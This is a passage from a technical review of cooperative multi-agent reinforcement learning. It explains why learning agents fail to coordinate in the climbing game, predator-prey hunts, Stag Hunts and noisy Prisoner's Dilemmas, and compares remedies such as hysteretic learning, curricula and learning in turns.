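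With no penalty, all the methods learned to hunt, though DICG's agents caught the prey in fewer steps. With a penalty, only DICG reached the best performance quickly and reliably. Agents that used only their own observations learned slowly and ended up somewhat below that level. Agents that received all the observations never achieved a positive return under any penalty. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the size of the combined observation and the crude method of joining the individual observations end to end.

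None of these agents was a pure independent learner. Even those that acted on their own observations were trained with a critic, a network that estimates future reward from all the agents' observations.

### Why central training can fail too

The failure is even more striking in QMIX, a popular form of centralised training. QMIX gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its own actions, and a second network combines these values into one for the team. QMIX constrains the second network so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore find its part of the best joint action by itself, without a search through every combination.

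But QMIX's rule also means an agent must rank its actions in the same order whatever its partners do. QMIX therefore cannot represent a task where "catch" should rank first when a partner joins in and last when nobody does.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the effect in a small game. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 8 if both choose A, −12 if exactly one does and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of both choosing A at −7.76. That is close to −8, the average payoff of the five joint actions that include A, so QMIX had blended the payoff of 8 with the four payoffs of −12.

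*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) tested QMIX and QPLEX, another method that trains centrally, on the hunting task with a penalty of 2. Neither ever earned a positive return. QPLEX does not share QMIX's limit on what it can represent, so that limit cannot be the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues point to exploration, because a method that could represent the right values still has to see enough successful captures to learn them, and random actions rarely produce any. WQMIX, a variant of QMIX that gives good joint actions more weight, solved the task but failed on a harder version with 16 predators and 16 prey on a 16-by-16 grid, where each capture needed three predators.

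### Paying less attention to bad results

One family of remedies keeps the agents independent but makes them optimistic. The extreme case is distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000. An agent raises its estimate of an action's value after a good result and ignores every bad one, assuming its partner will learn to do its part. It also changes its policy only when it finds something better, which stops agents from switching back and forth between equally good equilibria. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, the agents provably learn the best joint policy.

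Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It compares the new target with the old estimate, and uses the difference $\delta$ as follows:

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ Q + \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha$$

Bad results still count, but for less. In the climbing game, suppose $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$ and the partner plays at random. The row agent's estimate for A settles around the value $v$ at which increases and decreases balance:

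$$11 - v = 0.1\,\big[(v - 0) + (v + 30)\big], \quad \text{so } v \approx 6.7$$

The same calculation gives about 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so A now looks best. In this game, $\beta$ has to be less than a fifth of $\alpha$, or C still looks best.

Lenient learning, developed by Panait and others, makes an agent less optimistic over time. Each action has a temperature $T$, which falls whenever the agent uses that action. The agent ignores a bad result with probability $1 - e^{-KT}$, where $K$ is a constant. With $K = 1$, it ignores 86% of bad results at a temperature of 2 and 10% at a temperature of 0.1. It begins much like an agent that judges each action by its best result and ends like one that judges by the average. By then, if all goes well, its partner has stopped exploring, so the average is a fair guide to the action's value.

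Optimistic agents overvalue an action when its low rewards come from chance. In one version of the climbing game, the agents earn either 14 or 0 with equal probability when both choose B. The average is still 7, so A is the better choice. An agent that looks only at the best result values B at 14 and A at 11. A hysteretic agent with $\beta = \alpha/10$ whose partner always chose B would value B at about 12.7, which is also too high.

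Matignon and colleagues tested several methods on the ordinary climbing game, on this version, and on one where every payoff is random. The figures show how often the agents learned to choose A together.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | Random payoff for B, B | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
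| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ keeps both the average and the best result for each action, and tracks how often the best result occurs. The more often it occurs, the more the agent relies on it rather than on the average. The method was the most robust of the four, but it works only in games with a single state.

Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, object that lenient learning has too many settings to tune and does not suit complex environments. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) argues that both hysteretic and lenient learning help agents discover cooperation but lack a principled way to maintain it.

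### Discarding misleading episodes

Palmer and colleagues turned the climbing game into a multi-step task. Two simulated firefighters each pick up a piece of equipment and then must put out a fire together. Explosives correspond to A, a fire extinguisher to B and a fire blanket to C. In one layout the agents can see each other choose, and in the other they choose in separate rooms.

Hysteretic and lenient learners did better in most settings when they could see each other, because whichever agent chose second could match its partner's choice. In separate rooms, lucky rewards misled lenient learners that stayed lenient, while those that stopped being lenient underestimated the best action because it failed when they coordinated poorly.

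Palmer and colleagues' solution, NUI-DDQN, tries to separate bad luck from bad coordination:

1. The agents explore at random, and each one records the highest total reward it has received with each piece of equipment.
2. For each piece of equipment, the agent also sets a minimum acceptable reward. This starts at the highest reward and falls slowly, but only after episodes that come close to that highest reward.
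3. If an episode earns less than the minimum, the agent leaves it out of the memory from which it learns. It also leaves out episodes that fall more than one standard deviation below its recent average for that equipment.
4. The agent averages over the episodes it has kept.

An agent can thus learn that a choice sometimes yields 14 and sometimes 0, while ignoring the −30 it gets when its partner picks something else. NUI-DDQN mostly reached the best joint policy in both layouts, with both fixed and random rewards, although a couple of runs faltered in separate rooms when all the rewards were random.

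The method works only if the lowest reward for good coordination is higher than the punishment for poor coordination. Otherwise, the agent cannot tell bad luck from poor coordination. The agent also has to know which choice it made in each episode. That was easy here because each agent could look up what equipment it had used, but many tasks have no such label.

### Valuing actions in pairs

Coordination graphs deal with the problem at its source, by giving values to combinations of actions. Each agent is a point in the graph, and a line joins two agents whose actions affect each other. The team's value is then a sum of terms for single agents and terms for pairs:

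$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(a_i, s) + \sum_{\{i,j\}} f_{ij}(a_i, a_j, s)$$

In the climbing game, the pair term can be the payoff table itself, so the 11 and the −30 have separate entries. For larger teams, pair terms require far fewer values than a full table of joint actions. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint actions in every state, but only 28 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 700 values. However, if a capture needs three predators at once, no sum of pair terms can represent its value exactly.

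Earlier methods mostly needed a person to draw the graph in advance, but DICG learns it. A network turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers, and a second component computes how much attention each agent should give every other agent. DICG then mixes the lists according to these weights. It does not calculate explicit values for pairs of agents, so it follows the idea of the graph more closely than the formula.

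Li and colleagues built two versions. In one, the agents exchange this information whenever they act. In the other, only the critic uses it during training, and the agents act without it afterwards. As the penalty for lone attempts grew, the agents paid more attention to distant partners, which fits the greater need to gather a group before attacking.

*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) tested agents on a task in which only those with the strongest signals should act, and added a penalty for failures to coordinate. The success of every rival method dropped sharply, but that of the paper's own method did not. Its method uses a graph to make agents' action choices depend on one another, and its performance collapsed when the links between agents were removed.

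Sheng and colleagues study the same problem in terms of agents' beliefs about each other. In one of their tasks, two particles have to reach a landmark at the same time and lose reward if one arrives alone. With many existing methods, the particles learned to avoid the landmark. Sheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, agents escape relative overgeneralisation if each agent's model of its partners comes to match how they actually behave. Their method produces this match by having the agents negotiate over their actions during training, which independent learners cannot do.

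### Starting without the penalty

CURO leaves the learning method alone and changes the order of the tasks. If the penalty stops agents from discovering joint captures, they can first learn to hunt without it. Shi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the agents on the real task, and record how badly they do.
2. Make a series of easier tasks that differ only in the size of the penalty, starting with the smallest.
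3. Train the agents on the easiest one until they stop improving.
4. Move them to the real task, and keep both their networks and their stored experience.
5. If they now do much better than in step 1, stop. Otherwise, train on the next task in the series and try again.

For the hunting tasks, one easier training task with no penalty was enough for QMIX to solve both the eight-predator and 16-predator versions, which WQMIX could not solve.

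Keeping the stored experience mattered. Agents that keep only their networks start the real task knowing how to hunt, but early failures under the new penalty can quickly teach them to stop. The old successes counteract this until the agents have collected new ones. Lone attempts also appear in the old records without a penalty, which is wrong for the real task, so the agents eventually need to replace those records.

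The main limitation is that someone must be able to reduce the penalty. That is simple if the reward function has an explicit term for failed coordination, but much harder if the penalty comes from the environment itself, as when a robot drops a table. The easier tasks also add training time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still evaluate newer methods on the old tests. Lin and colleagues used both the climbing game and the penalty game in 2025, and two other recent papers used the hunting task with harsher penalties.

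Zhang and colleagues argue that the best joint action looks bad partly because agents rarely succeed at it, and not just because of the rule built into QMIX. Each joint action influences learning in proportion to how often the agents try it while exploring. In their small game, the payoff is 8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. An agent that averages over its partner's actions prefers A once its partner plays A more than 37.5% of the time. A partner choosing at random among the three actions plays A 33% of the time, so a modest change in exploration could make the agent prefer A.

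They therefore add a second set of networks, which estimate the best return each action can lead to, and use them only for exploration. Most of the time the agents act on their ordinary estimates. When they explore, they favour actions that could turn out very well, so several agents are more likely to try the risky action together. Lucky rewards could still lead to too much exploration, but the ordinary estimates still include bad results in full, so this approach is less exposed to chance than distributed Q-learning.

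Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study where training can get stuck. They call a joint action a stable point if agents that currently prefer it will still prefer it after further training. QPLEX can have several stable points that are worse than the best joint action. With WQMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not stable, so the agents can find it and then stop preferring it.

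Their own method, MRVF, chooses in several rounds. After each round it subtracts the value of the joint action just chosen from every cell, and replaces negative results with 0. Suppose the agents in the climbing game first choose C, C, worth 5. The table then becomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a random partner, the row agent's averages are now 2, 1 and 0, so A is the obvious choice. The −30 has disappeared because MRVF no longer distinguishes joint actions that are slightly worse than (C, C) from disastrous ones. When a further round brings no improvement, the agents keep their last choice.

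The results on the hunting task with eight predators, or in Zhang and colleagues' version an unspecified number, are as follows.

| Method | Penalty 2, Shi and colleagues | Penalty 2, Zhang and colleagues | Penalty 4, Zhang and colleagues | Penalty 5, Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | fails | stops hunting | stops hunting | stops hunting |
| VDN, which adds up the agents' values | not tested | succeeds | fails | not tested |
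| QPLEX | fails | not tested | not tested | stops hunting |
| WQMIX | succeeds | succeeds slowly | succeeds slowly | fails |
| The paper's own method | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Every method that Tao and colleagues tested did well without a penalty, so the predators could all learn to hunt, and the penalty made them give up. Results for the same method in different columns are only roughly comparable because the papers used different settings. WQMIX's results depend especially on how much weight it gives to poor joint actions.

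With MRVF, the agents also need access to one another's provisional choices, and to a central estimate of what those choices are worth, before each move, so they can't act alone after training. MRVF also can't help if the agents never happen to succeed. In a game with five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions earned a positive reward. MRVF still did better than competing methods, but it no longer found the best joint action reliably.

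## A Stag Hunt between two agents that are both still learning

In the climbing game and the hunting tasks, all the agents received the same reward, so a failed attempt to cooperate hurt the whole team. In a Stag Hunt, each agent has its own reward, and a failed attempt hurts only the agent that made it. The same outcome is still best for both agents, but they can lose it because each is still learning what the other will do.

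### The best equilibrium and the safest one

Two hunters choose at the same moment whether to go for a stag or a hare. It takes both of them to catch the stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives one hunter's payoffs in a typical version.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4, so unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses the standard names for these equilibria. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because both players earn more there. Hunting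 hare together is risk-dominant because hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either (3 on average, against 2 for stag).

Call the three payoffs $r_c$ for hunting stag together, $r_h$ for hare and $r_s$ for hunting stag alone. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, stag is the better choice when

$$q\,r_c + (1-q)\,r_s > r_h, \quad \text{that is, when } q > p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s}$$

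With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the threshold $p^*$ is 0.75. Suppose the partner intends to hunt stag, but on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds it picks either action with equal probability. It then hunts stag with probability $1 - \varepsilon/2$, which is below 0.75 when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5. If the partner acts at random 60% of the time, hunting stag earns 2.8 on average, compared with 3 for hare, so the best response is to hunt hare alone, even though the partner would prefer to cooperate.

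The threshold also helps determine which equilibrium the agents learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider agents that hold a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt stag, choose the best response to it, and update that belief after each round. If both beliefs start above $p^*$, both agents hunt stag and their beliefs rise further. If both start below, the agents end up hunting hare. If they start on opposite sides, the result depends on the details of the learning rule. With a threshold of 0.75 and starting beliefs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both beliefs start above the threshold in 1 case in 16 and below it in 9 cases in 16.

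### What the payoffs explain on their own

The payoff for hunting stag alone affects which equilibrium the agents reach, although nobody hunts stag alone in either one. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) examines this for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise expected reward. In its version of the game, hunting stag together pays 4, and hare pays 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise. If hunting stag alone pays 0, stag is the better choice when the partner hunts stag with probability above 0.5. If it pays −9, that threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. The paper proves that policy-gradient learners are unlikely to reach the stag equilibrium when this payoff is very low. Ten runs per setting with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, showed the same pattern.

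Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on how likely they are to discover joint hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid, where a plant was worth 1 point and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it together. An agent that stepped on the stag alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so early in training an agent often met it alone and learned to keep away. In another version the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it because they rarely reached it at the same time.

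An agent's threshold also depends on what it values. If it values its partner's reward as much as its own, hunting stag alone is worth (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, and so is hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. Its threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.375. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such agents prosocial. In the two-action game, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, since a partner that keeps hunting stag gives a selfish agent a reason to hunt stag too. In the grid Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. In a five-player game where the lowest contribution determined everyone's payoff, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

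### When exploration looks like defection

Agents that have learned to hunt stag together may later stop doing so. *The Price of Paranoia* (April 2026) attributes this to their continued learning. When one agent explores, some of its partner's hunts fail. The partner sees only the failures and cannot tell whether the agent was exploring or has changed its policy. It then hunts stag less often, so more of the first agent's hunts fail too.

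The two explanations are hardest to tell apart near the threshold. Stag's average advantage over hare is $(r_c - r_s)(q - p^*)$, while the standard deviation of its payoff is $(r_c - r_s)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In the game with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, if the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, stag is better by 0.2 on average, but its payoff has a standard deviation of 1.6. Even after 64 stag hunts, the standard error of the agent's estimate of stag's average payoff is 0.2, as large as the advantage.

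The paper argues that cooperation then collapses exponentially and irreversibly. For an agent that starts slightly above the threshold, by a margin $\epsilon$, it gives the probability of hunting stag at time $t$ as

$$p(t) \approx p^* + \epsilon\, e^{-\lambda \delta t}$$

where $\delta$ is the partner's exploration rate and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that grows with the learning rate. This formula doesn't produce a collapse by itself. The second term shrinks but always stays positive, so the agent approaches $p^*$ from above and never crosses it.

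Something else has to push the agent across the threshold. A run of failed hunts could do it by chance, and exploration can do it even if neither agent misjudges the other. Suppose both agents act at random on 20% of rounds and hunt stag 80% of the time on the rest. Each then hunts stag with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is just below the threshold. Stag now earns 2.96 on average, so both agents correctly learn to hunt it less, which lowers its value further. If they had stopped exploring in time, each would have faced a partner that hunts stag 80% of the time, and both would have learned to hunt it more.

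An agent below the threshold can still recover, so "irreversibly" is also too strong. The agent keeps moving towards hare only while its partner stays below the threshold too. If the partner returns to stag, the agent can slowly do the same, like the robot that had almost stopped lifting the table.

### Why caution makes cooperation harder

One might expect a more cautious agent to cope better with an unreliable partner. A common way to make an agent cautious is to penalise actions whose rewards vary a lot. In the Stag Hunt, this penalises stag, because hare always gives the same reward.

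Suppose an agent values an action at its average payoff minus $\beta$ times the standard deviation, so that a larger $\beta$ means more caution. It is indifferent between stag and hare when

$$r_s + q(r_c - r_s) - \beta (r_c - r_s)\sqrt{q(1-q)} = r_h$$

Moving $r_s$ to the right and dividing by $r_c - r_s$ gives

$$q = p^* + \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The new threshold is always above $p^*$, so *The Price of Paranoia* is right that this kind of caution makes cooperation harder. But its formula, $p^* + \beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}/(r_c - r_s)$, divides the added term by the payoff spread one time too many. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the game unchanged, but in that formula it would reduce the effect of caution to a tenth.

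The corrected effect is large. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and $\beta = 0.25$, the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.84, whereas the paper's formula gives 0.78. With $\beta = 1$ it rises to 0.96, so an agent that cautious would stop hunting stag if its partner acted at random in more than about 9% of rounds. An agent that considers only its average payoff would tolerate random actions in up to 50% of rounds.

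Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, found the same effect on a 9-by-9 grid. The reward was 4 for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, so stag was the better choice on average only if the partner's probability of hunting it was above a threshold of 0.5. The most cautious agents settled on hare, with a team return near 20, and the least cautious settled on stag, with a return near 60. The method computes an equilibrium for all the agents together at each step, so they were not learning independently. The paper is also inconsistent about whether higher values of its caution parameter mean more or less caution. The results are described here using the interpretation that fits the paper's comparison agents, which ignored risk and learned to hunt stag.

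Caution also made agents less vulnerable to partners that began to act erratically after training. The hare hunters lost little, because their payoff did not depend on the partner. Gonzales and colleagues also tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. When the partner repeated one fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their performance. The least cautious kept less than 40%, although they had done about as well as the others in training. Caution hurts agents in the Stag Hunt because they have a safe option and must give it up to reach the best outcome.

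### Learning less from an unpredictable partner

*The Price of Paranoia* proposes making the agent's learning cautious and leaving its view of rewards alone. Its method, RATTL, works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a running estimate $\hat{p}$ of how often its partner hunts stag.
2. It measures the partner's unpredictability as $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, which is greatest when $\hat{p}$ is one half.
3. After hunting stag, it multiplies its policy update by the trust factor $\tau = 1/(1 + \beta\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}))$. Here $\beta$ controls how strongly updates shrink.
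4. After hunting hare, it makes the full update, since the partner had no effect on the result.
5. It raises $\beta$ when rewards fall, and lowers it again when they recover.

Hysteretic learning shrinks only the updates from bad results, while RATTL also shrinks those from successful hunts. If the partner permanently stops hunting stag, $\hat{p}$ approaches zero, RATTL treats the partner as predictable again, and the updates return to full size.

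The paper claims that this lowers the threshold to about $p^* - \beta p^*(1-p^*)/(r_c - r_s)$. Whether it does depends on the agent's recent rewards. Policy-gradient methods usually compare each reward with a baseline $b$, here the agent's recent average. On average, the agent moves towards stag if $\tau(Q - b) > r_h - b$, where $Q$ is stag's average payoff. Solving for the partner's probability gives a threshold of

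$$q = p^* - \frac{\beta\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\,(b - r_h)}{r_c - r_s}$$

Near the threshold, this matches the paper's formula if $b$ is exactly 1 above the hare payoff. At $\beta = 1$, a recent average of 4, from successful hunts, would lower an agent's threshold from 0.75 to about 0.70, while a recent average of 2 would raise it to about 0.80. RATTL may therefore help agents keep cooperating, but it can make it harder for them to start. The effect fades as the baseline catches up with current rewards.

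Some of the paper's predictions don't follow from its own formula. For a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, it lists a new threshold of 0.58, but the formula gives 0.68.

In the main experiment, agents trained for 3,000 episodes with a partner whose probability of hunting stag was redrawn at random at every step. With $\beta = 1$, RATTL agents learned to hunt stag consistently, and still did so more than 92% of the time when the partner's behaviour was noisier. With $\beta = -1$, which enlarges the updates, they hunted stag about 10% of the time. Ordinary PPO agents hunted stag about 63% of the time in the main comparison and 75% in the tests with extra noise. The gap between RATTL and PPO is surprising, because with $\beta = 1$ the trust factor never falls below 0.8.

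The partner in this experiment was not learning, so the result cannot show whether RATTL stops two learners from undermining each other. Hunting stag may not even have been the better choice against this partner. If the random draws favoured neither action, the partner hunted stag half the time on average. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, hunting stag would earn 0 on average, while hunting hare would earn 2.

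A second experiment compared attitudes to risk over 200 episodes. When partner noise was 40%, cautious agents ended up cooperating about half the time. Agents that sought risk and agents that ignored it both stayed above 90%. This supports the argument about caution, but it is awkward for the claim that ordinary learners lose cooperation, because the agents that ignored risk were ordinary learners. (The paper calls $\beta = 1$ risk-seeking in the first experiment and risk-averse in the second.)

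### The same learner with a fixed partner

The payoffs determine how unreliable a partner can be before cooperation is no longer worthwhile, while learning affects how unreliable the partner becomes. To separate these effects, one can keep the game and the noise the same and change only whether the partner learns. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) makes this comparison for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

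In their experiments, each action had a fixed chance of being reversed, so an agent that meant to cooperate sometimes defected. The agents knew this chance and used it to judge what the partner had intended. At 10% noise, an agent that had just seen mutual cooperation expected its partner to intend to cooperate again with probability 0.907. If it then saw a defection, the probability that this was an accident was

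$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.907}{0.1 \times 0.907 + 0.9 \times 0.093} \approx 0.52$$

so an accident was slightly more likely than a deliberate defection. At 15% noise, the agents had learned to expect cooperation with probability only 0.761, and the same calculation gives 0.36. Deliberate defection had become the better explanation. Agents that retaliated for that reason gave their partners real defections to learn from.

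When two such agents played each other for 5,000 rounds, both cooperated in about 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. Because of the noise, even two agents that always tried to cooperate would both succeed in only 90%, 81% and 72% of rounds, respectively.

Mahadew and Shock also varied how often the agents updated their model of the partner. The table shows how often both players cooperated in these shorter runs when the partner was either another learner or a fixed tit-for-tat player.

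| Noise | Learning partner, update every 5 rounds | Learning partner, every 50 | Tit-for-tat, every 5 | Tit-for-tat, every 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 92% | 95% | 86% |
| 5% | 16% | 82% | 82% | 75% |
| 10% | 17% | 74% | 65% | 52% |
| 15% | 11% | 37% | 33% | 23% |

Faster updates helped cooperation a little when the partner played tit-for-tat. When both agents were learning, cooperation collapsed with faster updates at just 5% noise, although the same fast learner cooperated 82% of the time with a fixed partner at that noise level. The payoffs and noise were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the partner's learning. Each figure is an average over only five runs, but the gap is very large.

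Mahadew and Shock stress a different contrast, that cooperation collapses abruptly between two learners but not between a learner and tit-for-tat. The table supports this less clearly. With slow updates, the cooperation rate between learners fell from 74% to 37% as noise rose from 10% to 15%, but the rate with tit-for-tat also fell by more than half. Tit-for-tat retaliates after every accident, so cooperation with it declines even though it never learns.

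The payoffs matter too. In a Stag Hunt where hunting stag together yielded 4, hunting it alone yielded 1, and hunting hare yielded 3 or 2 depending on the partner, the same kinds of agents lost cooperation only gradually. Hunting stag is the best response in that game when the partner hunts stag more than 50% of the time. It remains the best response even at 25% noise, because a partner that means to hunt stag still does so 75% of the time.

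### Nine hundred agents with one network

In a large group, each agent's exploration can affect distant agents through its neighbours. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid that wrapped around at the edges. Each agent repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, choosing one action for all four games. It observed only its own last action and theirs. All 900 used and trained a single neural network, so they were not strictly independent learners.

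Each agent got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector got $1 + D$ and a lone cooperator $-D$, with $D$ between 0.10 and 0.40. A temperature again set how random the agents' choices were. It fell steadily over 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by $B$, its average temperature over the first half. They then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at one low temperature, averaging over 30 runs.

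With $D = 0.25$, cooperation was fairly high for $B$ up to about 0.2 and then fell steadily as $B$ rose. Weng and Lee also found that the largest $D$ at which agents cooperated at least 55% of the time shrank as exploration increased. Since the test temperature was always the same, the agents must have learned different policies. The pattern persisted on grids with sides of 40 and 50, and with different network sizes, memory sizes and optimisers.

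Weng and Lee conclude that one network cannot represent cooperation well when it learns from so many exploring agents, and that incentives alone cannot explain the decline. But exploration does change the incentives. Defecting earns an agent exactly $D$ more in the current round, whatever its neighbours do, so cooperating can be worthwhile only if it makes them more likely to cooperate later. If only the next round is counted, with $D = 0.25$ and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an agent's cooperation has to raise each neighbour's probability of cooperating by about 20 percentage points. Neighbours that act more randomly respond less to what the agent does, so agents trained with them may have been right to learn to defect.

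Splitting the agents into ten random groups, each with its own network, made cooperation less sensitive to exploration. As exploration increased, the largest $D$ that still allowed cooperation first fell, then levelled off and partly recovered. But the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15%. Each network also had only 90 agents to learn from.

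Information about training helped more. Weng and Lee gave the network the current temperature, a signal of training progress, or both. The temperature alone helped slightly at low and medium exploration but did harm at high exploration. The progress signal alone helped a great deal, but only within a narrow range. With both, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased. A defection is more likely to be exploration early in training than near the end, and these signals let the network treat the two cases differently. This is the study's best evidence that part of the problem lies in what the agents can observe.

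When every agent had four neighbours, cooperation followed nearly the same curve on the grid, in a network of loosely connected clusters and in a random network. The exception was a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few connect distant agents. Cooperation was low there even with little exploration. The paper's abstract states that random networks eliminate cooperation, but its results show this only for the small-world network.

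### Group size and crowding

Coordination can also fail when agents have no reason to defect, as it did on the larger and more crowded grids in Yamaguchi's experiments. Each agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.005 per step, whatever the others earned. The whole group reliably reached the goal in some settings and almost never did in others. The study identifies a third regime between these, in which coordination repeatedly formed and broke down during training.

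With 16 agents on a 16-by-16 grid, arrival times quickly converged. With 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid, the group alternated between coordination and collapse, although this grid was less crowded. The larger grid made the goal harder to find and allowed arrival times to diverge more.

Success fell as groups grew partly because Yamaguchi counted a trial as a success only if every agent arrived. If each agent independently had a 99% chance of arriving, a group of 2 would succeed 98% of the time and a group of 128 only 28%. Episodes also ended once the total reward reached 0.8 per agent, which in a large group could happen before the last agents arrived. The fall in group success therefore overstates how much worse individual agents became, and changing policies cannot account for all of it.

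## Learning in turns while the other agents stay fixed

In Mahadew and Shock's experiments, the same fast learner cooperated far more often with a fixed partner than with one that was also learning. An obvious remedy is to let only one agent learn at a time. The others' policies stay fixed during its turn, so its learning problem is stationary.

### How MA2QL works

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*, apply this idea to agents that share a reward. Their method, MA2QL, works as follows:

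1. All the agents act in the environment, and each records its own observations, actions and rewards.
2. One agent updates its Q-values from its own records. The others keep acting but don't learn.
3. After a set number of updates, the next agent takes its turn.
4. The cycle repeats until training ends.

In ordinary independent Q-learning, every agent updates after each round of experience. Switching between this method and one where agents learn in turns while the others stay fixed only requires swapping two lines of code. The agents exchange no messages and share no network parameters.

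### Why the turns come to an end

Suppose two agents share a reward, and $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the team's expected return. In its turn, agent 1 replaces its policy with a best response to $\pi_2$. It could have kept its old policy, so the new one cannot be worse for the team. The same holds for agent 2, which gives

$$J(\pi_1^{0}, \pi_2^{0}) \le J(\pi_1^{1}, \pi_2^{0}) \le J(\pi_1^{1}, \pi_2^{1}) \le \dots$$

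Rewards are bounded, so the return cannot rise forever. Once no agent can raise it alone, the agents are at a Nash equilibrium.

The argument fails if both agents change at once, because each then responds to a policy that the other has just dropped. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three agents estimate an unknown number. Each agent multiplies its own noisy reading by a factor, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. The best factor for all three is about 0.86.

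Suppose all the factors start at 0. Each agent's best response is 2, to make up for partners that contribute nothing. If all three switch to 2 together, the team overshoots. They then switch to −0.67, then 2.89, and the swings keep growing. If they take turns, the first agent chooses 2, the second 0.67 and the third 0.22, and over further rounds all three approach 0.86.

Su and colleagues prove that turn-taking also works when each agent's Q-learning stops short of an exact best response. Each agent's estimates only have to be close enough to rank its best action first, and that action must be strictly better than the alternatives in every state. The proof covers tables of Q-values, but not the neural networks MA2QL uses in larger tasks, which learn partly from records of earlier turns.

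### Results against independent Q-learning

Su and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of experience and the same number of updates per agent. When $n$ agents take turns, each one learns for $1/n$ of the time, so it makes $n$ times as many updates during its turn. If every agent has its own computer, the updates take about $n$ times as long, because the other computers sit idle.

In a randomly generated game with three agents and 30 states, MA2QL settled at close to the best possible return in fewer than 100 learning steps. Independent Q-learning took about 2,000 steps and settled at a lower return.

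MA2QL's advantage took longer to appear in some harder tasks, including two of three navigation tasks where independent learners improved faster at first but finished behind. In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, both methods won every time on an easy map, and MA2QL did better on two harder ones. It also did much better at controlling simulated robots when separate agents moved different joints.

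The length of a turn affected the results. On a one-legged hopping robot with three agents, turns of 4,000 updates led to a mediocre policy, though it was still better than the one independent learning found. Turns of 8,000 and 40,000 updates learned at different speeds but reached similar final results, both better than with 4,000.

Simultaneous learning does not always do worse than learning in turns. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system in which agents and a mediator learn in turns, but reports that they usually reached similar solutions when they all learned at once.

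### Letting the other agents learn slowly

Nekoei and colleagues try to avoid the idle time. In their multi-timescale method, one agent learns at a fast rate while the others learn at a slow one, and the agents rotate the fast role on a fixed schedule. The method is the same as turn-taking if the slow rate is zero, and the same as independent learning if the two rates are equal.

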